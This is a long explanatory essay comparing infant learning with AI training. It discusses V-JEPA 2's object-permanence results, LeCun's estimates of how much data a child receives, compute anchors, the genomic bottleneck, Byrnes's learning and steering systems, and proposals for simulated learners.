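Longer delays can help to distinguish a brief memory from a learned regularity or a representation of an object. V-JEPA 2's trace of a moving ball becomes too weak within a fraction of a second to affect the model's choice, so the model may need only a brief memory to pass short tests. New situations can help to distinguish the last two. Cosmos, a network that predicts video piece by piece, kept a still, hidden ball for more than two seconds but lost one inside a moving box. If it had represented the ball as an object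 inside the box, it should have moved the two together. Xie and Alanwar also trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on ordinary video with different parts hidden. It then usually predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it disappeared, a rule that works for objects that usually stay still, such as cups and chairs, but not for moving balls.

Studies of what happens inside these networks have not yet settled whether they represent lasting objects. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads information about motion widely over its codes instead of keeping it in a slot for each object. The codes that show which way a ball is moving are also nearly independent of those that show whether an event is possible. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, likewise found information about physics in several kinds of video network, but not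 as a single, uniform ability. The networks don't seem to keep a list of objects with positions and speeds. But a brain may not keep one either, and a network could represent a lasting object in a form that is spread out and hard to read.

Researchers have a similar dispute about infants. Haith thought that a fading trace of the box could explain the drawbridge result, while Spelke thinks that babies represent the box as an object that persists. Babies' memory for hidden things also has limits that look a little like V-JEPA 2's, such as four-month-olds' trouble with wide boxes. But the evidence for babies is stronger, because they react appropriately in several quite different experiments, including Spelke's with falling objects, where they never see the impossible moment. V-JEPA 2 passes some tests but gives the wrong answer when researchers change the support under a ball or ask about the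 hidden region itself.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that a network can learn to detect some violations of object permanence from ordinary video, without built-in objects, but only poor evidence that any of the tested video networks keeps track of a hidden object as reliably as a five-month-old seems to. This may soon change, because training can improve particular cases quickly. The results with boxes suggest that the change needed could be small, since the encoder already held the information and a short period of training got the predictor to use it.

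## How much experience infants have, compared with AI training data

According to Yann LeCun's *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2, the network that lost track of a hidden ball within a fraction of a second, was trained on a million hours of video. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and a baby of three and a half months for about 1,000. Measured in hours, babies learn from far less than AI systems do. But LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, counts bytes instead, and has long argued that a small child takes in at least as much data as a large language model.

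### LeCun's estimate

LeCun compares the text that language models train on with the signals that travel from a child's eyes to the brain. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the April 2026 version, a model trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, which makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 90 terabytes. The child's side of the sum is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

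LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the model. Neither estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, so it would be safer to call the two amounts equal.

Two years earlier, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave the child 50 times more. The table shows what he changed.

| | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per nerve fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
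| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text total, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's total divided by text total | 58 | 1.3 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 45. A factor of 4.5 comes from larger text figures, which rose partly because training sets had grown. The other factor of 10 comes from a changed assumption about the nerve fibres. Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that LeCun, at a summit in Paris, was already saying only that the child had seen "as much data as the biggest LLM".

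The lower figure has better support. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second each, depending on their type. The whole retina has about 100,000 of these cells and sends 875,000 bits per second, or about 1.1 bytes per second per cell. At that rate, two human eyes with a million fibres each would send about 2.2 megabytes per second.

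LeCun's older figure is closer to the most the nerve could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the capacity of one optic nerve at about 100 million bits per second, or 12.5 bytes per second per fibre, by assuming that strong stimulation makes every fibre fire 50 times a second. Ordinary scenes don't make every fibre fire that fast. Koch and colleagues' lower figure may also be somewhat high, because they treated each cell as an independent channel, and neighbouring cells send some of the same information.

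### The first three and a half months

Babies show signs of depth perception and object permanence within months, so the relevant amount of experience is what they have had by then, not over four years. If a baby is awake for 10 hours a day, she has been awake for 1,060 hours by three and a half months (106 days). At 2 megabytes per second, her eyes have sent about 8 × 10¹² bytes to her brain, a fifteenth of the four-year total. The table repeats this calculation for the ages at which earlier experiments found each ability.

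| Sign of the ability | Age | Waking hours | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size constancy | A few days | About 30 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Looking longer when a ball seems to have passed through a barrier | 2.5 months | 760 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Stereopsis for things nearer than the point of focus | 12 weeks | 840 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Reacting to the drawbridge event (some babies) | 3.5 months | 1,060 | 8 × 10¹² |
| Stereopsis for things beyond that point | 17 weeks | 1,190 | 9 × 10¹² |
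| Searching for a fully hidden toy | 8 to 9 months | 2,600 | 2 × 10¹³ |

These figures are upper limits on the visual experience babies could have used, and babies may have needed much less. For example, if stereopsis begins when part of the visual cortex matures, most of those 840 hours may have contributed nothing to it.

Still, the hours help in judging arguments about how little babies have seen. By the time stereopsis appears, a baby has been awake for about as long as the 868 hours of video from which the Zero-shot World Model learned to judge depth, so she has had time to learn it. We can't say the same of size constancy, because newborns already show it after perhaps 30 hours awake, much of that spent feeding or half asleep, and no network has learned to judge distance from so little experience.

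### Why bytes mislead

The total depends heavily on where in the visual system one measures it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second in each eye. A review, *The restless brain*, says that only 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. According to Zheng and Meister, people can act on only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for instance, types two five-letter words a second, and each letter carries about one bit of information because the other letters make it easy to guess.

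| Where one measures | Bits per second | Bytes by 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, both eyes | 3.2 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Optic nerves | 16 million | 8 × 10¹² |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Behaviour | 10 | 5 × 10⁶ |

A baby of three and a half months has received 1,500 terabytes or 5 megabytes, depending on which row is used. LeCun's comparison uses the optic nerve, and it would come out very differently with any other row. The optic nerve is a reasonable choice because anything a child learns by sight has to pass through it. But his figure counts everything that arrives, and much of that may leave no lasting trace.

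Zheng and Meister think that very little of the information in visual experience shapes the brain. Their example is kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes, so that the edges the kittens saw were all within about 20 degrees of upright, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that the range is 4.5 times narrower takes only log₂(4.5), or about 2 bits, although the kittens looked at stripes for weeks. But the calculation covers only one simple statistic, and it would surely take more than 2 bits to describe how near and far things shift as the head turns. The limit of 10 bits per second is also based on what adults can report or do. Zheng and Meister accept that experience could in principle shape the brain by a route that bypasses this limit, but they haven't seen a convincing proposal for one.

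Much of what the eyes send is also repetition. A baby who stares at a lampshade for ten seconds receives 20 megabytes, but nearly everything in the tenth second was there in the first. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards it as dense with information about how the world works. He has a point, because a network that learns by prediction can learn only if each frame is partly predictable from earlier ones. But because of the redundancy, doubling the bytes doesn't double what there is to learn.

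The figure of 2 megabytes per second is probably too high for a young baby, because it is based on adult guinea pigs and a newborn's vision is blurred. With 20/400 vision, the finest detail a newborn can see is 20 times as wide as the finest an adult can see, so she can distinguish only about a 400th as many points in the same small patch of the view.

Text has the opposite problem, because people have already compressed it. In an interview with LeCun, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested that language contains much more information per byte than vision does (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The sentence "The ball is still behind the sofa" takes 33 bytes, while a child who watches the ball roll there for three seconds receives 6 million bytes. Both are equally useful for finding the ball. LeCun replied that language carries too little detail to build a model of the physical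 world, and that most of what people know comes from observing and acting on that world.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, suggest why both could be right. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "sofa" can be short because the listener already knows what sofas look like and that a ball can fit behind one. The 33 bytes can stand in for 6 million only if the listener has that knowledge, which a baby doesn't yet have.

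Blind children are perhaps the best reason not to put much weight on byte counts. They come to understand that objects persist, so a child doesn't need 10¹⁴ bytes of video to understand this. LeCun said in Paris that blind children get their data from touch. Xie and Alanwar cite a 1980s estimate of about a million bits per second for touch, a tenth of the same source's figure for vision. They found no modern estimate for touch as a whole.

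### Hours, scenes, words and operations

The comparison comes out very differently in other units. In this table, the AI figure in hours is the amount of video used to train V-JEPA 2, and the other AI figures are for a large language model.

| Unit | Baby of 3.5 months | Child of 4 years | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of experience | 1,060 | 16,000 | 1 million |
| Bytes | 8 × 10¹² | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
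| Words | Under 8 million | Under 105 million | 20 trillion |
| Arithmetic operations | About 10²² | About 10²³ | About 10²⁶ |

The four-year-old and the AI system are level in only one of the four units, LeCun's. The AI system's total is about 60 times the child's in hours, 800 times in operations and 190,000 times in words.

Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high count of 105 million words for a child. It assumes that the child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and estimates that the real number is at least ten times lower. Xie and Alanwar report that people take in between 30 and 400 million words by the age of 20. LeCun's current training set is about 50,000 to 700,000 times as large. This gap matters for comparing how children and machines learn language, but babies see depth long before they understand speech.

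Hours of video are a fairer unit for these two abilities, but the hours differ in variety. A million hours of internet video come from a huge number of places, while a baby may spend most of her first three months in a few rooms with a few people. She sees far fewer distinct scenes, but sees each from many angles and in changing light. Nobody seems to have a good count of distinct scenes, partly because it is unclear when one scene becomes another. For some purposes, seeing fewer scenes may not be a handicap. For example, the chicks in the automated chambers saw a single object for a week and could then recognise it from new viewpoints.

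Comparing infants with AI by counting arithmetic operations requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used such an estimate to forecast how much computing it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world. One of her yardsticks was the "lifetime anchor", the amount of computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ operations.

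A frontier language model now uses more than that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each adjustable connection. A model with 500 billion connections and LeCun's 3 × 10¹³ tokens would therefore need

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is about the scale of the leading models of 2026, and some 90 times the lifetime anchor. Language models passed 10²⁴ operations in the early 2020s without learning as efficiently as people do. Cotra would not have been very surprised, since she gave the lifetime anchor only a 5 per cent weight in her forecast. She thought it likely that engineers would need much more computing than a brain does, because evolution had already shaped the brain to learn well.

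The operation counts are the least certain numbers in the table. Estimates for the brain range from roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on how much of a neuron's chemistry counts as computing. At the top of that range, a brain would perform slightly more operations in thirty years than a frontier training run uses.

### What infants see and do

Linda Smith, Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and their colleagues asked parents to record daily life using cameras worn on the heads of babies aged one month to two years. In the first few months, babies had a face in view for about 15 minutes of every hour, usually one of the same few faces, close up. By the first birthday, this had fallen to about 6 minutes, while hands appeared more and more often. At first, these were mostly other people's hands.

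At 15 minutes an hour, a baby of three and a half months has seen about 265 hours of faces. Faces are useful for learning depth because they look larger as they approach and smaller as they move away, and they cover different parts of the room as they move. Hands are a more obvious source of evidence about hidden objects, because they pick things up, cover them and put them away. But hands become common in a baby's view only after the age at which looking experiments find the first signs of object permanence. If babies learn object permanence by watching things disappear, they must learn it mostly from people and furniture. Knowing how often a two-month-old sees something disappear and come back would be more useful than knowing how many bytes she receives, but head-camera studies have mostly counted faces, hands and objects.

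Babies also select what they see. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, records where young children look with small cameras aimed at their eyes. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes how Yu used to point things out to his own children, until he saw recordings from their point of view and realised that they couldn't see what he was pointing at. When a toddler picks up a toy, it fills much of her view and hides the clutter behind it. Yu and colleagues trained some networks to recognise objects using video from toddlers' head cameras and others using video from their parents', and those trained on the toddlers' video did better. Both sets of video showed the same play sessions, so the advantage came from how the children looked at and handled things. An hour of this video is more useful for training than an hour from a camera on a shelf.

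Toddlers get a lot of practice walking. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed children aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The children averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. One of the researchers told Popular Science that they took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregiver wasn't playing with them. Toddlers take about 9,000 steps a day, according to *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*, a study of how babies' kicking relates to walking. At the hourly rates Adolph's team measured, that is nearly four hours of free play and about 65 falls. At that pace, a child might take 1.9 million steps and fall 14,000 times between 12 and 19 months.

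Few of those steps follow a straight path. A toddler crossing a room may stop halfway to pick up a piece of lint, so she practises starting, stopping and turning on whatever floor she is on. This practice is a plausible source of the skill that the babies in Adolph's studies showed at slopes and drops, but it comes far too late to explain how babies first see depth or keep track of a hidden box.

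### Before birth

LeCun's estimate starts at birth and counts only what a child sees while awake, but the brain is active for months before birth. A fetus begins to move in the second month of pregnancy and responds to sounds in the last few months. Human fetuses may also have retinal waves, as other mammals do, before their eyes have seen anything. The last three months of pregnancy last about 2,200 hours, twice the time a baby has spent awake by the age of three and a half months. Sleep after birth may also count as experience. Mark Blumberg, whose work on the motor cortex came up earlier, has argued that the twitches of sleeping infants send the brain signals that help it learn the layout of the body.

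Prenatal activity is hard to convert into an amount of data about depth or hidden objects, because a fetus sees no surfaces at different distances and nothing going behind anything else. The activity could still prepare the visual system to learn quickly, so that the baby learns more from its first thousand hours of experience.

Some people treat evolution as the rest of a child's training data. This is a much larger addition, since animals have been using their eyes for more than 500 million years. Cotra's "evolution anchor" is an estimate of all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since the first neurons. It comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ human lifetimes' worth.

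A child inherits its mother's genes but not her experience of watching objects disappear and return. Natural selection affects which genes are common mainly through who survives and has children, which is very crude feedback. An animal that misjudges one jump and dies provides a single result for a whole lifetime of looking, whereas a network in training adjusts all its connections after every small batch of examples. Evolution also differs from training in what it changes. It alters the eyes, the wiring of the brain and the rules by which connections strengthen. This is more like engineers trying out many designs for a learner and keeping the ones that work than like giving one learner more to study.

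### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome also limits how much evolution can pass on. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that the human genome is far too small to specify how a brain is wired, and called this the genomic bottleneck. Zheng and Meister put figures on a similar comparison. The genome has about 3 billion bases, and each can hold 2 bits because there are four kinds of base. The genome can therefore hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, even if every base helped to build the brain. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording the strength of each takes about 5 bits, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 80,000 times what the genome can hold.

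A full description of the brain's wiring must include where each synapse leads, as well as its strength. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing the destinations of all 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the size of the genome.

The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections, and a short rule can specify many connections. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, which repeat across the retina. A change to one gene can alter the same circuit in thousands of places. Convolutional networks save space in the same way, by reusing the same filters across an image.

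Zador argued that the bottleneck may be useful as well as limiting, because it favours rules that work in many circumstances over details that suited one ancestor. He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. They compressed the connections of a trained network into a much smaller description, then built new networks from that description. Some of the new networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones without any training of their own.

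The genome, at 0.8 gigabytes, is too small to specify what every object looks like, but it has room for short rules such as "whatever shifts more between the two eyes is nearer" and "keep heading for the place where it went out of sight". So the bottleneck, which is sometimes taken as an argument against nativism, rules out only some kinds of innate knowledge. Newborn chicks may show how knowledge is split between genes and experience. A chick's genes can't contain a picture of its own mother, so it has to imprint on her, but what it does when she goes out of sight could be the same for every chick and take up very little of the genome.

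## Arguments for and against the child as a benchmark for AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a thinking machine with a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's mind directly. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He didn't expect the first design to be right, so an engineer would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Turing compared the design to what a child inherits and the engineer's judgement to natural selection, though he hoped the engineer would be faster.

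His proposal therefore included a search for a good starting design as well as an education. Since then, researchers have compared machines with children for at least four purposes:

- to prove that a learner can get a long way on limited data
- to measure how efficiently a machine learns
- to list the abilities a machine should acquire, and in what order
- to estimate how long a machine will take to learn

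The comparison is much better for some of these purposes than for others.

### Proof that limited data can be enough

A four-year-old can find hidden toys, pour water and hold a conversation after about 16,000 waking hours, which shows that a learner can acquire these abilities from that much experience. Lin and colleagues found that networks learned almost no words from children's video and speech, though they describe such loosely matched data as the kind on which people thrive. Without the example of children, one might have concluded that no learner could do much with it.

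A nativist can object that evolution supplied much of what the child knows, so the child hasn't learned it from limited data. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much detailed knowledge a child can inherit through it. Even if core knowledge is entirely innate, a fairly compact starting design and a few years of experience are enough to produce what a young child knows. The child proves that such a design exists, but engineers may not be able to find it, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do so.

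### What a measure of efficiency leaves out

Babies also need little energy to learn. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) estimate that a baby takes in about 270,000 kilocalories (roughly 314 kilowatt-hours) in the first year. Training a large network can take thousands of times as much energy. They conclude that babies need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than machines do.

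Babies may need less experience than networks partly because they have less to learn, so the difference doesn't by itself show that babies have a far better way of learning. Brenden Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), describe children as having "developmental start-up software", an early understanding of number, space, physics and other people's minds. If this understanding is unlearned, a network that starts with random connections has to learn from data what the baby got from evolution. If babies, like the chicks that had never seen one thing hide another, need no experience of hidden things to understand object permanence, the ratio of a network's hours to a baby's would be undefined, because the baby's hours would be zero.

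Descriptions of AI can also understate how much was built in. DeepMind described its game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) argues in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that this was overstated and that AI researchers need to pay more attention to innateness. The programs had no human games to learn from, but their designers had given them the rules and a procedure for searching through possible moves.

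The comparison is fairer when evolution can't have supplied the answer, as with the words of English or the rules of a new video game. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, suggest counting how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language. But an adult who picks up a new game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that a character who walks behind a wall is still there. The game would therefore test how well a learner uses what it already knows, while the language test comes closer to measuring how well it learns from scratch.

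Depth perception and object permanence are harder to test fairly, because nobody knows how much of either a baby has to learn. Researchers could build different abilities into a network, such as comparing the images from two eyes, and measure how much training data each one saves. This would not show which of those abilities are built into babies.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, who suggested the unlearned tracking routine for chicks, thinks that a child does start from scratch in most of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume initially produces signals that help the animal no more often than chance, and becomes useful only by learning. This part, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a set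 of structures beneath the cortex. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus. It works from birth and contains circuits that evolved for particular jobs.

He gives an invented example of how they might work together. Suppose a bird hatches with a brainstem circuit that can recognise a good song but cannot produce one. Another part of its brain tries out sounds, the circuit signals which are better, and the bird gradually learns its species' typical song. Most people would call that song innate, yet the part of the brain that produces it learned from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which praises Byrnes's theory, makes a similar point in machine-learning terms. A cost function is the score that training tries to improve, and evolution may have given the brain many of them, each training a different part of the cortex.

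If Byrnes is right, it is reasonable to compare a child's cortex with a network that starts with random connections. But for a fair comparison, the network would also need something like the brainstem's signals, and most networks trained on children's video get only the video.

Byrnes has several kinds of evidence. Newborn behaviour seems to depend mainly on the brainstem, as one would expect if the cortex had not yet learned anything useful. The cortex also has a broadly similar structure throughout, so a single learning method might handle vision, language and planning. And some wiring seems to be random on a small scale. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals in many different combinations, far too many for the genome to specify one by one. In fruit flies, a structure that seems to do the same job is wired differently even in genetically identical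 flies. If the mixtures are random, the cells that receive them could use them only by learning which ones are helpful.

Many researchers disagree with Byrnes's view that the cortex starts out with nothing useful in it. Byrnes names Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex contains specialised modules that evolved for particular tasks. Others think evolution has in effect pretrained the cortex, so it has useful content from the start. This is at least possible for artificial networks, since Zador and his colleagues built some that performed well before any training. Dupoux and colleagues write that no organism starts with a randomly connected nervous system. Byrnes could accept this about the animal as a whole and still hold his view of the cortex.

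According to Cusack and colleagues, brain imaging also shows that newborns already have adult-like networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together, and that some regions respond selectively to faces, places or bodies in infants aged two to nine months. Byrnes can reply that large-scale wiring is part of what he calls the architecture, and that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The learning could even have begun in the womb. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, because almost any early organisation in the cortex could count as either architecture or fast learning. The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a circuit in the cortex that guides useful behaviour before it has had anything to learn from.

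Spelke's view is fairly close to this. In her reply to critics, she speculates that all the core knowledge systems are in hard-wired structures below the cortex, and that their activity before and after birth shapes the cortex, which can change. She cites evidence that newly hatched chicks represent objects mainly in the optic tectum, the same midbrain structure that Byrnes suggested for his tracking routine. As far as she knows, no one has imaged such structures in chicks or infants during the relevant tasks.

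A baby could therefore have an unlearned system that keeps track of hidden things and helps the cortex learn about objects from scratch. Spelke would then be right that the child has core knowledge, and Byrnes would be right that the cortex learns from scratch. They could still disagree about how much the unlearned system contains.

### An order that machines need not follow

Tests based on infant experiments have helped researchers find gaps in what machines can do. For example, V-JEPA 2 can detect some impossible events and still lose track of a ball within a fraction of a second, which would have been easy to miss without these tests. Cusack and colleagues recommend more benchmarks of this kind because large networks sometimes fail badly at things people find easy.

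The order in which babies acquire abilities is less useful as a benchmark. A machine that learns from single photographs has only pictorial depth cues, so it has to start with the ones babies use last. Babies also can't search for hidden toys until they can control their arms, a delay that doesn't apply to a machine without arms. Some abilities may depend on others in any learner, but it is unclear whether a learner must pick out separate objects before it can expect them to persist. V-JEPA passed some tests of permanence without having objects built in, and nobody has shown that it represents them separately.

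Machines also acquire abilities in combinations that never occur in children. A vision-language model can explain why a ball behind a sofa still exists, yet fail to notice when a ball vanishes in a video. We can safely assume that a child who can give this explanation can also find the ball, but we can't assume the same of a machine. Tests of what babies can do are therefore still useful for machines that have passed much harder tests.

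### Are helpless babies pretraining?

A foal can walk on the day it is born, but a human baby takes about a year. One traditional explanation is that walking upright limits the width of the mother's pelvis, so babies with large heads have to be born early, while their brains are still immature. Cusack and colleagues doubt this. They describe a model of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal, which happen in much the same order in each species, though birth comes at different points in the sequence. Humans are born later in the sequence than many other mammals, and a newborn's senses already send plenty of information to a working brain.

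Cusack and colleagues suggest that babies are helpless because they are doing something like pretraining. In machine learning, pretraining means training a network to predict parts of a large body of data before training it for a particular task. The result, called a foundation model, can usually learn new tasks from far fewer examples. On this account, babies spend months building representations of the world before they connect them to actions. As support, the researchers cite work with simulated bodies, in which a network trained only to walk had to start again to learn another movement, whereas one that first learned by watching could adapt to many.

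Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reply that babies never have such a passive stage. Newborns act in ways that change what happens around them, and within weeks they cry to get a particular person to come. Between two and five months they make sounds to get an adult to respond, and the responses help them learn to speak. By three months, a baby's own experience of acting changes what she expects other people to do. They also argue that babies who walk early tend to develop language earlier, whereas they should do worse later if long pretraining were so valuable.

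The evidence that babies act from birth is convincing, and it counts against the idea that their early learning is unconnected to their actions. Cusack and colleagues had already accepted that infants may learn actively, but they give this a small role in their proposal. The evidence about walking is weaker, because a baby whose brain matures quickly might both walk and talk early, and a difference of a few months between babies does little to explain why humans take a year to walk when foals take a day.

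Monkeys seem to be a bigger problem for the pretraining account. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques, which are helpless for a shorter time, end up with visual representations quite similar to ours. If so, a year of helplessness can't be necessary for learning to see, though it might help with things only humans do. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that human infancy instead gives babies time to learn from other people. Even if a long infancy evolved for some other reason, a baby could still make good use of it.

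### Why childhood takes years

If childhood is long because children need that much data, its length could be a guide to how much data a machine needs. But children also have to wait for their bodies to grow and their brains to mature.

The age at which babies first show an ability can also overstate how much experience it requires. Infant rhesus monkeys anticipate a hidden object's return at about a third of the age at which human babies do. Unless monkeys gain much more from each hour of experience, babies have had several times as much as they need by that age.

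Bodily growth also accounts for some of the time. A child's eyes move farther apart as her head grows, so her brain has to keep adjusting how it turns disparity into distance. Her legs grow too, which changes how she has to balance. An engineer can bolt two cameras to a frame a fixed distance apart and calibrate them once, and a robot has its full strength on its first day.

Learning and maturation are difficult to separate in the brain. The fibres that connect its regions gain much of their insulation, which speeds up signals, in the first year after birth. Blumberg and Adolph concluded that early gaze depends on a different system from adult thought. Liu, Raz and colleagues disputed this in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*. In *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) defended their claim that the slow development of the motor cortex limits what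 researchers can infer from a young infant's behaviour. Byrnes cites the late arrival of cortical control as support for his theory, since a cortex that learns from scratch would have little to contribute at first. But cortical control could also arrive late because the connections are not ready.

Cusack and colleagues leave open how much of human infants' helplessness comes from motor limits and how much from a need to learn. Until someone can separate these, a child's age gives at most a rough upper limit on how much experience she needed, and we can infer very little from it about how many months a machine would take.

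### Learning by watching and by acting

Whether a learner needs to act is a separate question from how long learning takes. Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observing, usually by predicting what it will see or hear next, and System B learns by acting and adjusting to the results. They think children switch between the two all the time, whereas engineers usually train a network on one and then the other, and the network stops learning once it is released. They propose adding System M, a controller that decides what to attend to and when to watch, act or replay a memory.

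Learning by observation and learning by action can help each other. A learner that observes the world can build a model of it and use the model to predict what an action would do before trying it. Acting also lets the learner collect better data. For example, a baby who turns a cup around sees its far side, which she might wait a long time to see by chance.

Dupoux and colleagues cite babies' longer looking at impossible events as an example of learning by observation. They cite some of Spelke's experiments, but she interprets such results as signs of knowledge that babies did not learn by observation. Dupoux and colleagues do include some innate structure, because they propose that evolution fixes System M. They also list heights among the things that built-in detectors recognise. A built-in detector for heights fits mice better than babies, who become wary of drops only after they begin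 to crawl.

Action is most valuable for working out causes. Suppose a baby often sees her father say "light" and press a switch, and then the lamp comes on. She can't tell from watching whether the word or the switch turns on the lamp. If she presses the switch in silence, she finds out immediately. Someone else could also show her by pressing it without speaking, but she would have to wait for that to happen.

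Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses stories, including one about a digital child, to explain what machines still lack. She has long emphasised how much children explore. In a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she describes her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the spoon on the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, but rarely got any of it into his mouth. She suspects that recordings from babies' head cameras would show that such play is much more systematic than it looks. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) offers some support, at least for older children, by reporting that children and adults investigate causes differently depending on how controllable and variable the outcomes are.

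Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a way of searching for a good solution to a problem. The program makes random changes to its current solution. It keeps every improvement, but it also keeps some changes that make things worse, with probability

e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is how much worse the change is and T is called the temperature. If Δ is 2, the program keeps the change about 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 4, but only 2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. It starts hot, so that it tries many different ideas, and then cools down to refine the best one. Gopnik thinks children are in the hot phase and adults in the cool one. The analogy gives a good reason for a learner to explore before it settles down, but the program has no natural timescale. An engineer can cool it over a second or a week.

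Exploring does not always help, either. Lancaster University's *New paper on curiosity and word learning in infants* reports that children just under two learned new words equally well whether they chose what to learn about or an experimenter chose for them. Experimenters usually pick clear examples, so the experimenter may have done the useful exploring for the children who could not choose. Still, if the examples are good, it may not matter much who picks them.

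This seems to hold for depth perception too. The Zero-shot World Model learned from video of other people's movements to judge which point was nearer, and some of the carried kittens learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart once they had something interesting to watch. A machine may need to act to learn what its own body can do, much as babies do at the edge of a drop, but there is much less reason to think it must act to see that there is a drop.

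### Learning faster than real time

A child gathers experience only in real time, and babies can't share what they have seen. Machines have neither limit. V-JEPA 2's training video would take 114 years to play. A thousand robots that each work 16 hours a day would together collect 16,000 hours of experience in one day, about as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

More robots can't remove every delay, however. On the first day, all thousand robots would be beginners, and their 16,000 hours of data would be mostly clumsy attempts. They would have to improve and try again to see what happens when a robot moves well. If a skill takes 100 successive rounds of practice and each round lasts at least a minute, no number of robots can learn it in under 100 minutes. A glass of water also takes as long to fill for a robot as for a child.

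Simulation can speed up the glass, if the simulated water behaves enough like real water. Dupoux and colleagues want to use this to replace evolution as well as childhood. In their proposal, a set of numbers φ plays the part of the genome:

1. φ determines the starting state of Systems A and B, and all of System M.
2. The learner lives a simulated life, during which A and B change and M stays fixed.
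3. At the end, a score measures how well it did over its lifetime.
4. The program adjusts φ to improve the score, and new learners start again.

This resembles Turing's plan, but with a program instead of an engineer choosing the next child machine. Each simulated life provides only one result, so Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. A million simulated childhoods of 16,000 hours each would take 1.8 million years if run one after another. Ten thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could finish them in about 67 days.

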